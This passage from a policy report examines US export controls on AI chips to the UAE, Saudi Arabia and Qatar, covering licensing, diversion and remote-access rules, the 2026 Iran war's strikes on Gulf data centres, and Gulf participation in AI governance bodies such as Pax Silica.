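Chavez uses "drift" to mean a licensed data centre gradually moving away from American safeguards. In his example, a Gulf operator has licences for 100,000 chips. It adds a few thousand more to meet demand, then more power and cooling, then another building on the same campus. Each change looks minor and seems to comply with the rules, but after several of them, officials have not reviewed the data centre in its current form. If the operator expanded by 5 per cent ten times, it would have about 163,000 chips.

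Advanced chips need a licence however few the operator orders, so Washington would know about each purchase. But a licensing officer who approves 5,000 chips may be checking only whether the buyer can be trusted with them, and nobody may be checking whether the site has become large enough to train a frontier model. A limit on a site's total computing power, with a full review whenever the operator wanted to exceed it, would address this better than closer checks on each order. Operators can also increase computing power without adding chips, by replacing old ones with faster models.

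Chavez wrote that neither of the Trump administration's two main documents on AI exports explicitly addressed the problem. The UAE's newer plans may make it worse, because the next phases of the campus are likely to be spread over many locations. A limit on each site would miss much of the total. The 4 GW beyond the first cluster would fit in twenty sites of 200 MW, each with about 100,000 chips and none unusually large by itself. A limit on the operator's total would avoid this.

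### Data centres under foreign law

Saudi Arabia has proposed letting foreign law apply inside some data centres. In April 2025 its communications regulator published a draft Global AI Hub Law for public comment. Under the draft, a foreign government could have a data centre for its own use, with privileges like those of an embassy. A company could also run one for customers under the law of a country that had an agreement with Saudi Arabia. A looser arrangement would let a provider in Saudi Arabia serve foreign customers while their data remained subject to the laws and courts of a foreign state the kingdom had approved.

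The idea has precedents. Estonia keeps copies of important state records in a "data embassy" in Luxembourg under a 2017 agreement, and Bahrain passed a law in 2018 that applies foreign customers' own law to data they store there. Both were designed mainly for data storage. An AI data centre raises harder questions because it can also train new models.

The law would appeal to a European bank or ministry because a Saudi court could not order the operator to hand over the customer's data. But the customer would gain only limited control, since Saudi Arabia would still own the land and supply the electricity, and could repeal the law. The kingdom would have a real incentive to keep the arrangement in place, because it would want to keep its other customers, but the customer would have no legal guarantee that it would do so.

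The CLOUD Act already covers data that American companies control in Saudi Arabia, so they might benefit less from the draft than European companies. The draft also dealt mainly with data and would not clearly let an American regulator enter a data centre to count chips or stop a training run. Washington would still need inspection rights in its export licences or in a separate agreement.

### What the Iran war showed about physical risk

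Iran controlled none of the data centres in the Gulf but was able to stop some of them. In March 2026, its attacks damaged two AWS data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain. AWS services in the region were still disrupted in September, according to The Straits Times. Iran said it had struck cloud facilities because they supported military operations, and the US military used Anthropic's Claude for intelligence assessments during the war. A data centre that serves banks and hospitals can become a military target if an army rents computing capacity there or an enemy believes it does.

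In April, Iran's armed forces released a video naming Stargate UAE as a potential target, with a map of its supposed location. Two people later confirmed to Reuters that the site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and came under attack during the war. This location may bring better air defence, but it also puts the cluster near an existing Iranian target.

The UAE is revising its plans for the campus, according to six people who spoke to Reuters. It originally planned to put all 5 GW on a single site of 26 square kilometres. The first phase is expected to go ahead there with added protection, while the rest will probably be spread across the country. Officials are considering missile and drone interceptors, blast-resistant concrete, underground halls and backup power, and may put facilities with the most sensitive data inside mountains. G42 said work was progressing as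 planned. Reuters could not establish how much the changes would cost or how long they would delay construction.

Spreading the chips out would limit the damage from any one strike but make training harder. During a training run, thousands of chips constantly exchange results, which is easier over short cables inside one campus than between cities. Answering users' questions is less demanding because each question can go to a single site. The revised campus may therefore be better suited to running models than to training the largest ones, unless G42 also builds very fast connections between the sites.

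The war also gave some evidence that defences work. The UAE intercepted thousands of missiles and drones, according to *The Gulf sovereignty paradox*. The paper also describes the 2019 attack on Saudi Arabia's Abqaiq oil plant, which briefly halted nearly half of the country's production. Aramco restored full output within weeks because it had spare capacity and could replace parts quickly. A data centre could recover in a similar way if its owner had spare chips and kept copies of the model weights elsewhere. But few owners leave expensive chips idle, and G42 or HUMAIN might need a new American export licence to replace any they lost.

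## How far do US export controls limit Gulf bargaining power?

A Gulf government can provide the land and power for a data centre, but it needs the US government's permission, usually an export licence, to fill it with American chips. In July 2026 the United States exempted the UAE government and ten named companies from needing a licence for AI chips, although G42's exemption expires in April 2027. HUMAIN in Saudi Arabia and Qai in Qatar still need licences.

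### How a licence works

The company that ships the chips applies for the export licence, not the Gulf buyer. The applicant might be a server maker selling to HUMAIN, or Microsoft sending chips to its own systems in Abu Dhabi. It files with the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, and the application lists the chips, their value, the buyer, the final recipient and the expected users.

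BIS officials check who owns the recipient, whether it has broken the rules before, and whether it can keep prohibited users away from the chips. The Defense, State and Energy departments can review the application too. BIS then refuses the application or approves it, sometimes with conditions. The process can take months, according to Hindustan Times' *U.A.E. Rewarded With Coveted AI Chips for Supporting U.S. War in Iran*.

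Chavez expected the conditions for the Gulf to include a ban on Chinese technology and staff, records of how customers use the chips, audits, and a right for US officials to inspect. The records matter because inspectors can't tell from counting chips in a data center whether a customer in Shanghai is using them remotely. A log of which account used which chips would show this, if the operator had verified who was behind each account.

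American rules also cover what happens after delivery. HUMAIN would need US permission to resell its chips, even to another company in Riyadh. After a breach, BIS can revoke the licence, refuse new ones and impose a fine of up to twice the value of the transaction, or $100 million for 1,000 chips at $50,000 each. BIS can also put the company on its Entity List, which would cut it off from most American technology, and prosecutors can bring criminal charges for deliberate violations.

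US officials can threaten to cut off new chips, spare parts and software support to a data centre in Abu Dhabi, but they cannot enter it and take the chips back without Emirati consent. A cut-off would reduce computing capacity slowly. An operator that replaces a fifth of its chips each year would still have most of its capacity a year after a complete cut-off.

### From the 2023 controls to the UAE quota

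The Biden administration restricted AI chip exports to China in October 2022. A year later it announced further rules to close loopholes, effective 17 November 2023, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More products and countries added to export restrictions on advanced chips*. These rules extended the licence requirement to the Gulf. For a time they amounted to a near-ban on sales there, though not a formal one. *Trump's AI thaw*, from the European Council on Foreign Relations, reports that the controls halted or delayed large Gulf projects, and that Chinese companies offered AI platforms with few or no limits on their use.

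In September 2024 the US government approved chips for a Microsoft-run facility in the UAE, with limits on who could use them. That month BIS also launched a voluntary validated end-user programme for data centres. Operators that passed one thorough review could receive chips without a separate licence for each shipment. When Chavez wrote a year later, neither G42 nor HUMAIN had been publicly named as a member.

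In January 2025, just before leaving office, the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule. It was meant to keep advanced AI from malicious actors while letting countries and companies that accepted security measures buy large clusters of chips, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher export controls, new license exceptions aim to protect AI*. By default, a country such as the UAE could have imported about 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or their equivalent, over three years. Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule, but two days earlier the Trump administration said it would not enforce it. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) formally withdrew the rule in November 2026 and also ended the validated end-user programme, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

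President Trump visited the Gulf that same week in May 2025 and left with a preliminary agreement on chips for the UAE. It would reportedly have allowed up to 500,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips a year, with 100,000 for G42 and 400,000 for American companies operating there. One year's quota would have been ten times the old three-year cap, and each chip would have been several times faster. Five years at the full quota would fill the planned 5 GW campus in Abu Dhabi.

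### What did Washington approve, and what arrived?

The first approvals were far smaller than the quota. Microsoft said in November 2025 that it had received licences in September to send the UAE chips equivalent to 60,400 of Nvidia's older A100s. The chips were GB300s, which each do roughly eight times as much 16-bit arithmetic as an A100. By that measure, the licences covered about 7,500 chips, less than 2 per cent of the American companies' proposed allocation for one year.

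Later that November, the Commerce Department authorised G42 and HUMAIN to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s each, subject to security and reporting requirements. This was about a third of G42's proposed annual share. It was nearly twice the 18,000 chips HUMAIN had planned to start with, but only 6 per cent of the 600,000 it hopes to acquire.

| Recipient | Proposed | Publicly known approvals | Known deliveries |
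|---|---|---|---|
| American companies in the UAE | 400,000 chips a year | Microsoft: about 7,500 GB300s (2025), besides earlier licences; eight companies exempt since July 2026 | Microsoft: equivalent of 21,500 A100s by November 2025 |
| G42 | 100,000 chips a year | Up to 35,000 GB300s or equivalent (2025); exempt from July 2026 to April 2027 | No published total |
| HUMAIN | 18,000 at first, then hundreds of thousands over five years | Up to 35,000 GB300s or equivalent (2025) | Some AMD systems in use; no published total |

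The table probably understates the approvals, because US law keeps most licence information confidential and companies choose which approvals to announce. Deliveries are even less certain, because chips can sit in a warehouse or an unfinished data hall. G42's 35,000 chips would use only about 70 MW of Stargate UAE's first 200 MW, but OpenAI, Oracle or another American company might own the remaining chips.

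HUMAIN's newest agreement with Nvidia is for roughly 27,000 chips, most of them from a newer generation than the GB300. The limit is 35,000 GB300 equivalents, and each newer chip counts as more than one, so HUMAIN may need another licence before it can complete the plan.

### The 2026 exemption for the UAE

The UAE's position improved sharply in July 2026. BIS took it off two lists of countries that raise concerns about missiles and chemical weapons, and moved it to Country Group A:5, which consists mostly of close American allies. According to *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026), the UAE became the only member of the group outside the multilateral export-control regimes, in which states agree on common lists of goods to restrict.

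*Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), published in the Federal Register, still requires a licence to export AI chips to the UAE unless the final recipient and every end user are on an approved list. The list covers UAE government agencies, G42, its cloud company Core42, and eight American companies: Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI. It does not cover state-owned corporations or MGX, although BIS intends to review applications involving MGX favourably. The exemption might help the Technology Innovation Institute train larger models on its own chips, if BIS counts a government research centre as an agency.

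Other companies can apply to join the list. BIS will consider their ability to follow the rules and their past record, according to Mondaq's *BIS Upgrades The UAE From Country Group D To Country Group A* (2026), though The National Law Review's *BIS Eases US Export Controls for UAE* (2026) calls the process undefined. The commerce secretary has 30 days to decide, after consulting the secretary of state and the president's national security adviser. The Defense Department, which can object to an ordinary licence, has no stated role. A former Commerce official told Freifeld that the administration, which had argued over earlier licences for companies such as G42, would no longer have room for debate.

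The exemption sets no annual limit on chips. It also removes the licence requirement, and with it the conditions on logs and inspections that BIS would have attached. The two governments may have agreed such conditions separately, but they have not published the terms. BIS expects the change to save only about 50 licence applications a year across all kinds of goods, but one application can cover thousands of chips.

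Washington also kept a strong hold over G42. In explaining the rule, BIS wrote that G42 and Core42 would have to "become U.S. companies" by 6 April 2027 or apply again. Export-control specialists told EnterpriseAM (*Will G42 become a US company?*, 2026) that they had never seen such a requirement and did not know how the companies could meet it. G42 might only have to register in an American state, or it might have to sell a majority of its shares to American investors. It could also put its most sensitive business under a separate American-controlled board.

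Registering in Delaware would expose G42 to more American legal duties, but Sheikh Tahnoon could still control it. Selling a majority would let American shareholders choose the board, and Abu Dhabi would lose its leading AI company as an instrument of policy, though it would still have its laws, land and electricity. People who spoke to Hindustan Times said Emirati officials had indicated that G42 plans to become mostly American-owned. G42 told EnterpriseAM only that it already had substantial American ties and continually assessed its opportunities.

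Becoming an American company may not be enough by itself, because the binding text of the rule does not mention it. Under that text, both approvals expire automatically on 6 April 2027 unless BIS gives notice otherwise. G42 therefore seems to need a decision from Washington whichever option it chooses, and will have to negotiate as the expiry date approaches.

### Ties with China

The US has always worried about chip exports to the Gulf mainly because of China. In January 2024 the chairman of a US congressional committee on China asked the Commerce Department to consider restricting G42 over its alleged links to Chinese companies and the Chinese military. G42 denied the allegations. It had already begun removing Huawei equipment, and it said it had sold its Chinese investments.

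Some of those Chinese investments may have stayed in Abu Dhabi hands. Lunate, an Abu Dhabi investment manager with ties to Sheikh Tahnoon's business empire, later took over 42XFund, the technology fund through which G42 had held them. It is unclear how much of the Chinese portfolio went with the fund. The transfer weakens any claim that Abu Dhabi's leaders have given up their interest in Chinese technology, but it has little bearing on chip security, because a minority stake in a Chinese app company gives that company no access to G42's data centres.

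Abu Dhabi has refused to give up Chinese suppliers before. In December 2021 it suspended talks to buy American F-35 fighter jets, partly over conditions related to Huawei's role in its phone networks. Huawei still supplies Gulf telecoms companies and opened a cloud data-centre region in Riyadh in 2023. In September 2025 Saudi Arabia signed memoranda with three Chinese firms, BOE Technology, Kyland and Tsinghua Unigroup, on displays, industrial controls and semiconductors, according to ECFR. The Gulf states are trying to be useful to both the United States and China, and ECFR sees no sign that they intend to cut ties with China permanently. G42's break with Huawei looks more like a concession to get chips than a change in Emirati foreign policy.

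Alibaba needs a US licence to install Nvidia's best chips in its two Dubai data centres. BIS confirmed in May 2026 that companies headquartered in China need one wherever they operate (Wise, 2026, *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements*). The two other routes for diversion are that someone could ship licensed chips from the Gulf to China, or a Chinese company could rent them in the Gulf.

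There is no public proof that G42 or HUMAIN has allowed either. David Sacks, who was then President Trump's AI adviser, argued in May 2025 that physical diversion would be easy to detect because the newest chips come in large racks that an inspector can count. He was right about large clusters. A rack of 72 GB300s weighs well over a tonne, and the loss of several hundred racks from a data centre would be hard to hide. But smugglers can move eight-chip servers much more easily, and the UAE's ports and free zones handle a very large transit trade. BIS warned in the July rule that illicit networks might try to exploit them, although it praised the UAE's controls and keeps an export control officer there.

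In November 2026, BIS added licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because of "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion", as quoted in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The absence of Gulf states from this list is weak evidence in their favour, because they already needed licences and BIS had no reason to add them. Licence requirements covered around 40 countries before the change, according to The Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026).

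Talal Al Kaissi, the chief executive of Core42, responded to critics of the July exemption by calling some of the commentary "inaccurate" and arguing that the UAE's new status would strengthen AI security (Combs, 2026, *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*). His argument has some merit, because a company with licence-free access has a lot to lose from a single scandal. But Core42 is one of the few beneficiaries, and there are no published inspection results that outsiders could use to check his claim.

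The incentive to smuggle may also have shifted towards newer chips. In January 2026 BIS stopped presuming it would refuse licences to sell China certain older chips in the H200 class, and began judging applications case by case (Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026)). Chinese buyers who can get an H200 legally have less reason to pay a smuggler for one, but the GB300s going to the Gulf are a generation ahead, so they remain attractive.

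### The remote-access rule

Renting out computing power is harder to police than smuggling because no hardware is shipped. Until November 2026, no rule specifically limited how much computing a data centre outside China could sell to Chinese companies, though the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) maintains that an older rule already covered a centre used mainly by them. The new rule is meant to stop companies from using rentals to get round the controls on physical shipments, according to the bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). The Treasury and the National Security Council directed the rule's drafting, which suggests that Gulf governments now have to win over more than the Commerce Department.

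BIS measures a chip by its total processing performance (TPP), roughly the number of trillions of operations it can perform each second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is nearly 16,000. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a data centre that will provide more than 12 million TPP to companies based in China or other restricted countries. That is about 750 H100s, or fewer if the chips are newer.

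The limit is low for frontier training but not for other uses. At 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second per chip, 750 H100s would need more than 50 years to repeat a training run the size of Grok 4's, but only about five months to repeat Falcon 180B's. A Chinese company might stay under the limit by renting 700 chips from each of several data centres, but BIS would count the chips together if the company linked the data centres to train one model.

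Exporters also have to obtain evidence that the data centre has checked who owns and controls its customers. If the operator refuses, BIS will presume that the exporter knew about the prohibited use. The duty continues after delivery, and chips already in a Gulf data centre can come to need authorisation if the operator starts renting them to restricted customers, as The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains. Operators with existing arrangements have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain any licence they need, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

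G42's exemption does not protect it from the remote-access rule, because the July approval expressly leaves BIS's controls on prohibited uses and users in force, including that rule. Washington no longer examines each shipment to G42, but it can still act over a single customer. It can both examine shipments to HUMAIN and act over HUMAIN's customers, because the November rule also restored the formal licence requirements for Saudi Arabia's country group, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

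### What would each side lose without a deal?

Bargaining power depends on which side would lose more if they failed to agree. Gulf investors supply only a few per cent of the leading American developers' capital, so losing it in a bad year would hurt OpenAI but would not stop American AI development. Nvidia would lose a large customer, as the UAE's proposed annual quota is worth over $25 billion at around $51,000 a chip. But Nvidia could sell many of those chips elsewhere while demand exceeds supply.

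The UAE has also promised to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years, or $140 billion a year. That is more than all Gulf funds together were forecast to invest worldwide in 2026. The pledge is believable only if it includes spending by private companies, borrowed money and investments that would have happened anyway. The full sum is therefore not cash that the United States would lose without a chip deal.

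The July approvals depend on the UAE's commitment to match its AI data centres at home with investment in American ones, according to Mondaq's *BIS Eases Export Controls On The UAE* (2026). If the UAE had to match its 5 GW campus gigawatt for gigawatt, the American half would cost $150 billion at Stargate UAE's reported price of $30 billion per gigawatt. MGX's planned $10 billion a year would take 15 years to cover that, so the UAE would need partners and loans. Matching also gives the Trump administration an answer to the complaint that chip exports move computing capacity overseas. Owning American data centres gives the UAE more leverage over American infrastructure, but those data centres are under American law.

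The quick access to land and electricity that Gulf states offer is harder for Washington to replace. It will give them more leverage in negotiations once G42 has opened the first part of its Abu Dhabi campus.

The UAE's strongest bargaining advantage seems to have been its military support. According to Hindustan Times, it carried out dozens of airstrikes on Iran during the 2026 war, intercepted hundreds of missiles and helped keep oil moving through the Strait of Hormuz. After the war began, Emirati officials again asked for better export status, going directly to the White House, and this time they got it. BIS cited the UAE's support in the war when it announced the change.

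Saudi Arabia has a very large sovereign wealth fund, ample energy and its own chip deals with American companies, and its crown prince signed an AI memorandum with Trump in November 2025. But it does not have the UAE's new export status, according to Semafor's *UAE wins access to US AI chips and other advanced technology*, so money and energy were not enough to win the exemption. Comparing the two countries cannot isolate the effect of the war, because the UAE also has diplomatic relations with Israel and had been lobbying for years.

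If the US cut off chip exports, the Gulf would lose far more of its AI plans than the US would. Stargate UAE and most of HUMAIN's announced capacity depend on Nvidia or AMD chips, and OpenAI and Microsoft would have little reason to stay in data centers without them. However, four-fifths of the UAE's chip quota was meant for American companies, so cutting off the whole country would also hurt Microsoft and OpenAI. Cutting off only G42 would harm US interests much less, and the April 2027 deadline makes this easy to do.

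### Could the Gulf switch to Chinese chips?

In 2025 China could not have supplied the quantities the UAE wanted. In June, a senior Commerce official told Congress that Huawei would make at most 200,000 AI chips that year, and Chinese companies wanted most of them. The UAE's proposed quota alone was two and a half times as large. Huawei reportedly offered buyers in the UAE and Saudi Arabia a few thousand older chips, but announced no large sale. Its production and demand in China have both grown since then.

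Huawei partly makes up for weaker chips by connecting more of them. Its 2025 CloudMatrix system joins 384 chips and performs about 300 quadrillion 16-bit operations a second while drawing around 560 kilowatts, by outside estimates. Nvidia's 72-chip rack from the same period performs about 180 quadrillion on roughly 145 kilowatts. The Huawei system uses about 2.3 times as much electricity per operation, so a 1 GW campus filled with it would perform less than half as many operations as one filled with Nvidia racks.

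Chinese chips' higher power use would matter less to a Gulf state than to most buyers, because it has plenty of electricity. Supply and software are larger problems. Chinese factories cannot buy the most advanced lithography machines, which limits how fast their chips are and how many they can make. Engineers also write most AI programs for Nvidia's software and would have to adapt them for Chinese chips. These problems are manageable for a ministry that wants to run an Arabic chatbot based on Alibaba's Qwen, but they would seriously handicap a laboratory trying to catch up with OpenAI.

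Buying from Huawei would also put the supply of American chips at risk. In May 2025 BIS warned that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips could violate US export controls, because Huawei may have used American technology to make them. HUMAIN has reportedly promised not to buy any Huawei equipment.

Gulf negotiators can still gain leverage from the possibility of turning to Chinese suppliers, because American officials only have to worry that they might. Those officials remember that Chinese companies moved in when the 2023 controls slowed Gulf projects, and the Trump administration eased the controls partly to prevent a repeat. A Gulf state that did switch would end up with slower chips and no further American concessions. Gulf states can therefore bargain for more American chips, but they are much less able to use those chips in ways that the United States opposes.

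### World Liberty Financial

Some of the exchange between Abu Dhabi and Washington may have taken place through private business deals. According to Hindustan Times, Sheikh Tahnoon and others agreed to invest $500 million for 49 per cent of World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency company that the Trump family had recently started, four days before Trump's second inauguration in January 2025. The preliminary chip agreement followed in May 2025 and the exemption for G42 in July 2026.

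In 2025 MGX also used World Liberty's digital currency, USD1, to pay for a $2 billion investment in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The issuer of such a currency backs it with dollars or government debt and normally keeps the interest. At 4 per cent, $2 billion would earn $80 million a year for as long as Binance held the coins.

On the day the July rule came out, Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, objected that the administration was rewarding G42 and MGX after Sheikh Tahnoon had "secretly" bought into the Trump family's company. The White House has denied any conflict of interest.

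The order of events is consistent with Warren's suspicion but does not prove a quid pro quo. Sheikh Tahnoon had sought chips since the Biden administration, which approved some for Microsoft's facility in the UAE before he invested in World Liberty. HUMAIN and G42 each received approval for 35,000 chips on the same day, though no comparable Saudi stake in World Liberty is known. The war is also a plausible reason for the timing of the July exemption. But officials can have several motives at once, and the UAE obtained much better terms than Saudi Arabia.

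A conflict of interest exists when someone who can influence a public decision also stands to gain privately from a party to that decision. By that standard, the reported stake is a serious problem even if the president never discussed it with anyone handling chip exports. Proving that it changed the outcome would require internal messages, sworn testimony or evidence that political appointees had overruled licensing officers in G42's favour.

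## Which AI governance bodies do Gulf states take part in?

Gulf governments belong to many of the international bodies that discuss AI, in addition to bargaining with Washington over chips. The UAE and Saudi Arabia are members of most of these bodies, and Qatar of fewer. The bodies can require very little of their members, and no Gulf state was a founding member of the main network of government institutes that test frontier models.

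| Body or agreement | UAE | Saudi Arabia | Qatar | What members must do | Frontier AI? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNESCO Recommendation on the Ethics of AI, 2021 | Adopted | Adopted | Adopted | Report on progress every four years | Not specifically |
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | Signed | Signed | Did not sign | Nothing binding | Yes |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, 2024 | Signed | Signed | Did not sign | Nothing binding | Yes |
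| International AI Safety Report | Nominated an expert | Nominated an expert | No known nominee | Nothing; experts comment on drafts | Yes |
| Network of AI safety institutes, 2024 | Not a founder | Not a founder | Not a founder | Share research and testing methods | Yes |
| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | Open to all UN members | Open to all UN members | Open to all UN members | Nothing | In part |
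| Global Partnership on AI (GPAI) | Not a member in February 2026 | Joined February 2026 | Not a member in February 2026 | Support the OECD's AI principles | In part |
| BRICS | Joined January 2024 | Invited; status unclear | Not a member | Nothing on AI | In part |
| Pax Silica | Signed 14 January 2026 | Not a member | Signed 12 January 2026 | Nothing binding | Supply chains, including models |

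### The AI summits

Saudi Arabia and the UAE were among the 28 countries, including the United States and China, that signed the declaration at the first AI summit, which Britain held at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The signatories agreed that frontier AI could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm and that governments should study the risks together. At the second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, both Gulf states joined a ministerial statement that went slightly further, in which governments said they would work out the thresholds at which a model's risks become severe. They did not agree on any thresholds at the next summit, in Paris.

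The Paris summit in February 2025 focused more on investment and access to AI. The UAE signed its closing statement, but the United States and Britain refused. Evidently Abu Dhabi can take a different position from Washington when signing a document has no downside for it. India hosted the fourth summit in February 2026, and Switzerland is due to host the next in Geneva in 2027.

Two Emirati organisations, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute (TII), made more specific promises in Seoul when they joined 14 other developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, in the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each developer promised to publish a framework explaining how it would test its models, which risks it would consider intolerable, and what it would do if a model approached that level of risk. Each also promised not to develop or release a model if it could not keep the risks below the limits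 it had set.

G42's framework, published in February 2025, sets limits for two dangers, help with biological weapons and with cyberattacks. If G42 cannot secure a dangerous model well enough, the framework requires it to stop developing the model. TII has no known framework, although it trained the Gulf's largest model.

No outside body enforces these promises. They also apply to G42 mainly as a developer, but G42 matters to frontier AI because of the data centres it builds for others. When OpenAI runs a model at Stargate UAE, OpenAI's own safety rules apply.

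### Technical bodies, the UN and the OECD

Saudi Arabia and the UAE each nominated an expert to the panel that comments on drafts of the International AI Safety Report, which grew out of the Bletchley summit. A group of researchers led by Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, writes the report, which summarises the evidence on what advanced AI can do, what could go wrong and which safeguards work. Panel members can point out mistakes, but Bengio and the writers decide what the report contains, and governments need not act on it.

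The network of AI safety institutes does work closer to regulation. Its members develop tests for dangerous capabilities and compare results, so that countries testing the same model do not reach different conclusions only because their tests differ. The ten founding members in November 2024 were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. A Gulf government that wanted more say over frontier AI could gain a good deal from building a respected testing institute and applying to join.

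In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The experts serve in a personal capacity, so a Saudi or Emirati scientist on the panel does not speak for a government. Every UN member can attend the dialogue. Gulf officials had some influence earlier, because the UAE's AI minister, Omar Al Olama, and a Saudi specialist, Latifa Al-Abdulkarim, belonged to the advisory body that recommended creating both.

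Saudi Arabia has been more active than the UAE in bodies that deal with AI ethics and general policy. It joined GPAI, which the G7 launched and the OECD hosts, on 21 February 2026, according to Arab News' *Saudi Arabia joins global AI alliance* (2026). Argaam's *Saudi Arabia joins AI global partnership* (2026) puts the membership at 46 countries. Gad's *Saudi Arabia becomes first Arab country to join GPAI* (2026) reports that Abdullah Al-Ghamdi, head of the Saudi Data and AI Authority, announced the accession at the Indian summit, and that Saudi Arabia became the first Arab member. Members share research and help develop policy, but GPAI cannot require them to change their laws.

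The same authority hosted UNESCO's fourth global forum on AI ethics in Riyadh from 14 to 17 September 2026, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Delegations Arrive in Riyadh for UNESCO Global Forum on AI Ethics* (2026). A host can influence the programme and meet many ministers in a few days. But UNESCO's members had already adopted their main text on AI in 2021. It covers issues such as privacy, discrimination and human oversight, but does not address limits on frontier training.

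Two other groups connect Gulf states to China or could do so. The UAE and China both belong to BRICS, a group of large emerging economies whose leaders called in July 2025 for the UN to lead on AI governance. Saudi Arabia was invited to join BRICS in 2023 but has never clearly confirmed that it did. Also in July 2025, China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation with headquarters in Shanghai. No Gulf state is a confirmed member. Joining would fit the Gulf states' habit of working with both China and the United States, but it could make American officials less willing to approve chip exports to them.

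Gulf states have shown less interest in bodies with stronger rules. The Council of Europe's convention on AI opened for signature in September 2024 and binds the states that ratify it. Countries outside Europe can join, but no Gulf state was among the early signatories.

### What is Pax Silica?

Pax Silica is the US State Department's main programme on AI supply chains. ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026) describes its aim as reducing dependence on vulnerable suppliers of minerals, energy, chips and other AI inputs. American officials are thinking mostly of China, which refines much of the world's supply of several critical minerals, though the founding text does not name China.

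The *Pax Silica Declaration* is short and general. It uses the verbs "encourage", "seek" and "intend" to describe cooperation on investment security, infrastructure and trusted technology. Signatories hope to form partnerships on "frontier foundation models" as well as on chips, minerals and transport. They also recognise the importance of cooperating on "the enforcement of our respective policies" to protect sensitive technology, so each country keeps its own policies. The declaration has no rules on testing models, limiting training runs or inspecting data centres.

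Mondaq's legal guide *A Pax Silica Cheat Sheet For Business Cocktails And Other Occasions* concludes that Pax Silica is not a treaty and does not appear to be binding like one. The think tank CEPA is more critical, saying that the criteria for joining are unclear and the commitments vague. But a vague agreement can still matter if members use it to decide who gets easier access to technology and investment.

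Saeed Al Hajeri, the UAE's minister of state, said that membership of Pax Silica "gives you access and seats on the table" (The National, *UAE joins US-led Pax Silica to boost AI goals*, 2026). He also said that the UAE, as a trusted partner, would be able to get its investments through CFIUS review more quickly. If he is right, membership makes investing easier, whereas the usual suspicion is that states gain membership by investing.

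### Who joined Pax Silica, and when?

Sources differ on whether the UAE was a founding signatory of Pax Silica. CEPA says it was, and Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* includes it among the countries that formed the alliance in December 2025. However, South China Morning Post reports that the UAE took part in the December summit but did not sign, and Fortune (2025) reports that it joined the first discussions without signing.

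The UAE signed on 14 January 2026, at a ceremony held in Abu Dhabi by Al Hajeri and Jacob Helberg, the American under secretary of state for economic affairs. The UAE Embassy in Washington also dates the accession to January 2026. The confusion about when the UAE joined probably comes from treating everyone at the December summit as a founding member.

ITIF lists the seven founders as the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. Qatar became the eighth signatory on 12 January, according to MeriTalk, and the UAE was the ninth. Varghese, in *Major move*, lists Qatar as an original signatory, but his count of nine is correct only if the United States is included and Qatar joined before the UAE.

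The group then grew quickly. When a second summit opened in Washington in June 2026, it included India, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway, the Philippines and several others, according to Startmag. The European Commission signed for the EU on 25 June (European Commission, *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration*, 2026). Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, Kazakhstan and Panama joined the same week. ITIF counted 25 signatories by August, while Mondaq's guide counted 24 countries, perhaps because it left out the EU.

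Saudi Arabia is not known to have joined. In January Helberg said talks with Riyadh were in their "early stages". According to Varghese, he pointed out that the United States and Saudi Arabia already had a substantial AI deal, and did not say whether Washington would invite the kingdom into the group. Saudi Arabia was not on Startmag's list in June and did not sign a further declaration in November. Its absence in November is weaker evidence, since most members did not sign either.

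Some reports overstate the membership of Pax Silica. At the June summit, 35 countries signed a separate statement on AI opportunities. Middle East AI News' *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement* (2026) treats these countries as the alliance's members, but also notes that Bahrain signed without having joined. The 35 countries promised regulation that favours innovation, joint research, easier cross-border venture investment and wider access to computing capacity. They also agreed to explore exporting AI systems together.

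Pax Silica deals with governance as well as supply chains. Startmag reports that it promotes "innovation sovereignty" in opposition to the "digital sovereignty" favoured in some UN forums, which Helberg fears will lead to "synchronized mediocrity". The UAE takes part in both the American group and the UN discussions. This is easy while neither requires much of it, but could become difficult if the two produced conflicting rules.

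### What does the San Francisco Declaration commit signatories to?

On 15 November 2026 ten members signed the San Francisco Declaration at a "Founders Retreat". They were the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the UAE and Britain, according to the text in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026). These are the seven founders and the next three to join, Qatar, the UAE and India. Germany, the EU and the Netherlands did not sign, although ASML makes the Netherlands far more important to chip manufacturing than any Gulf state. Joining early seems to have brought the UAE and Qatar into a smaller and more active group.

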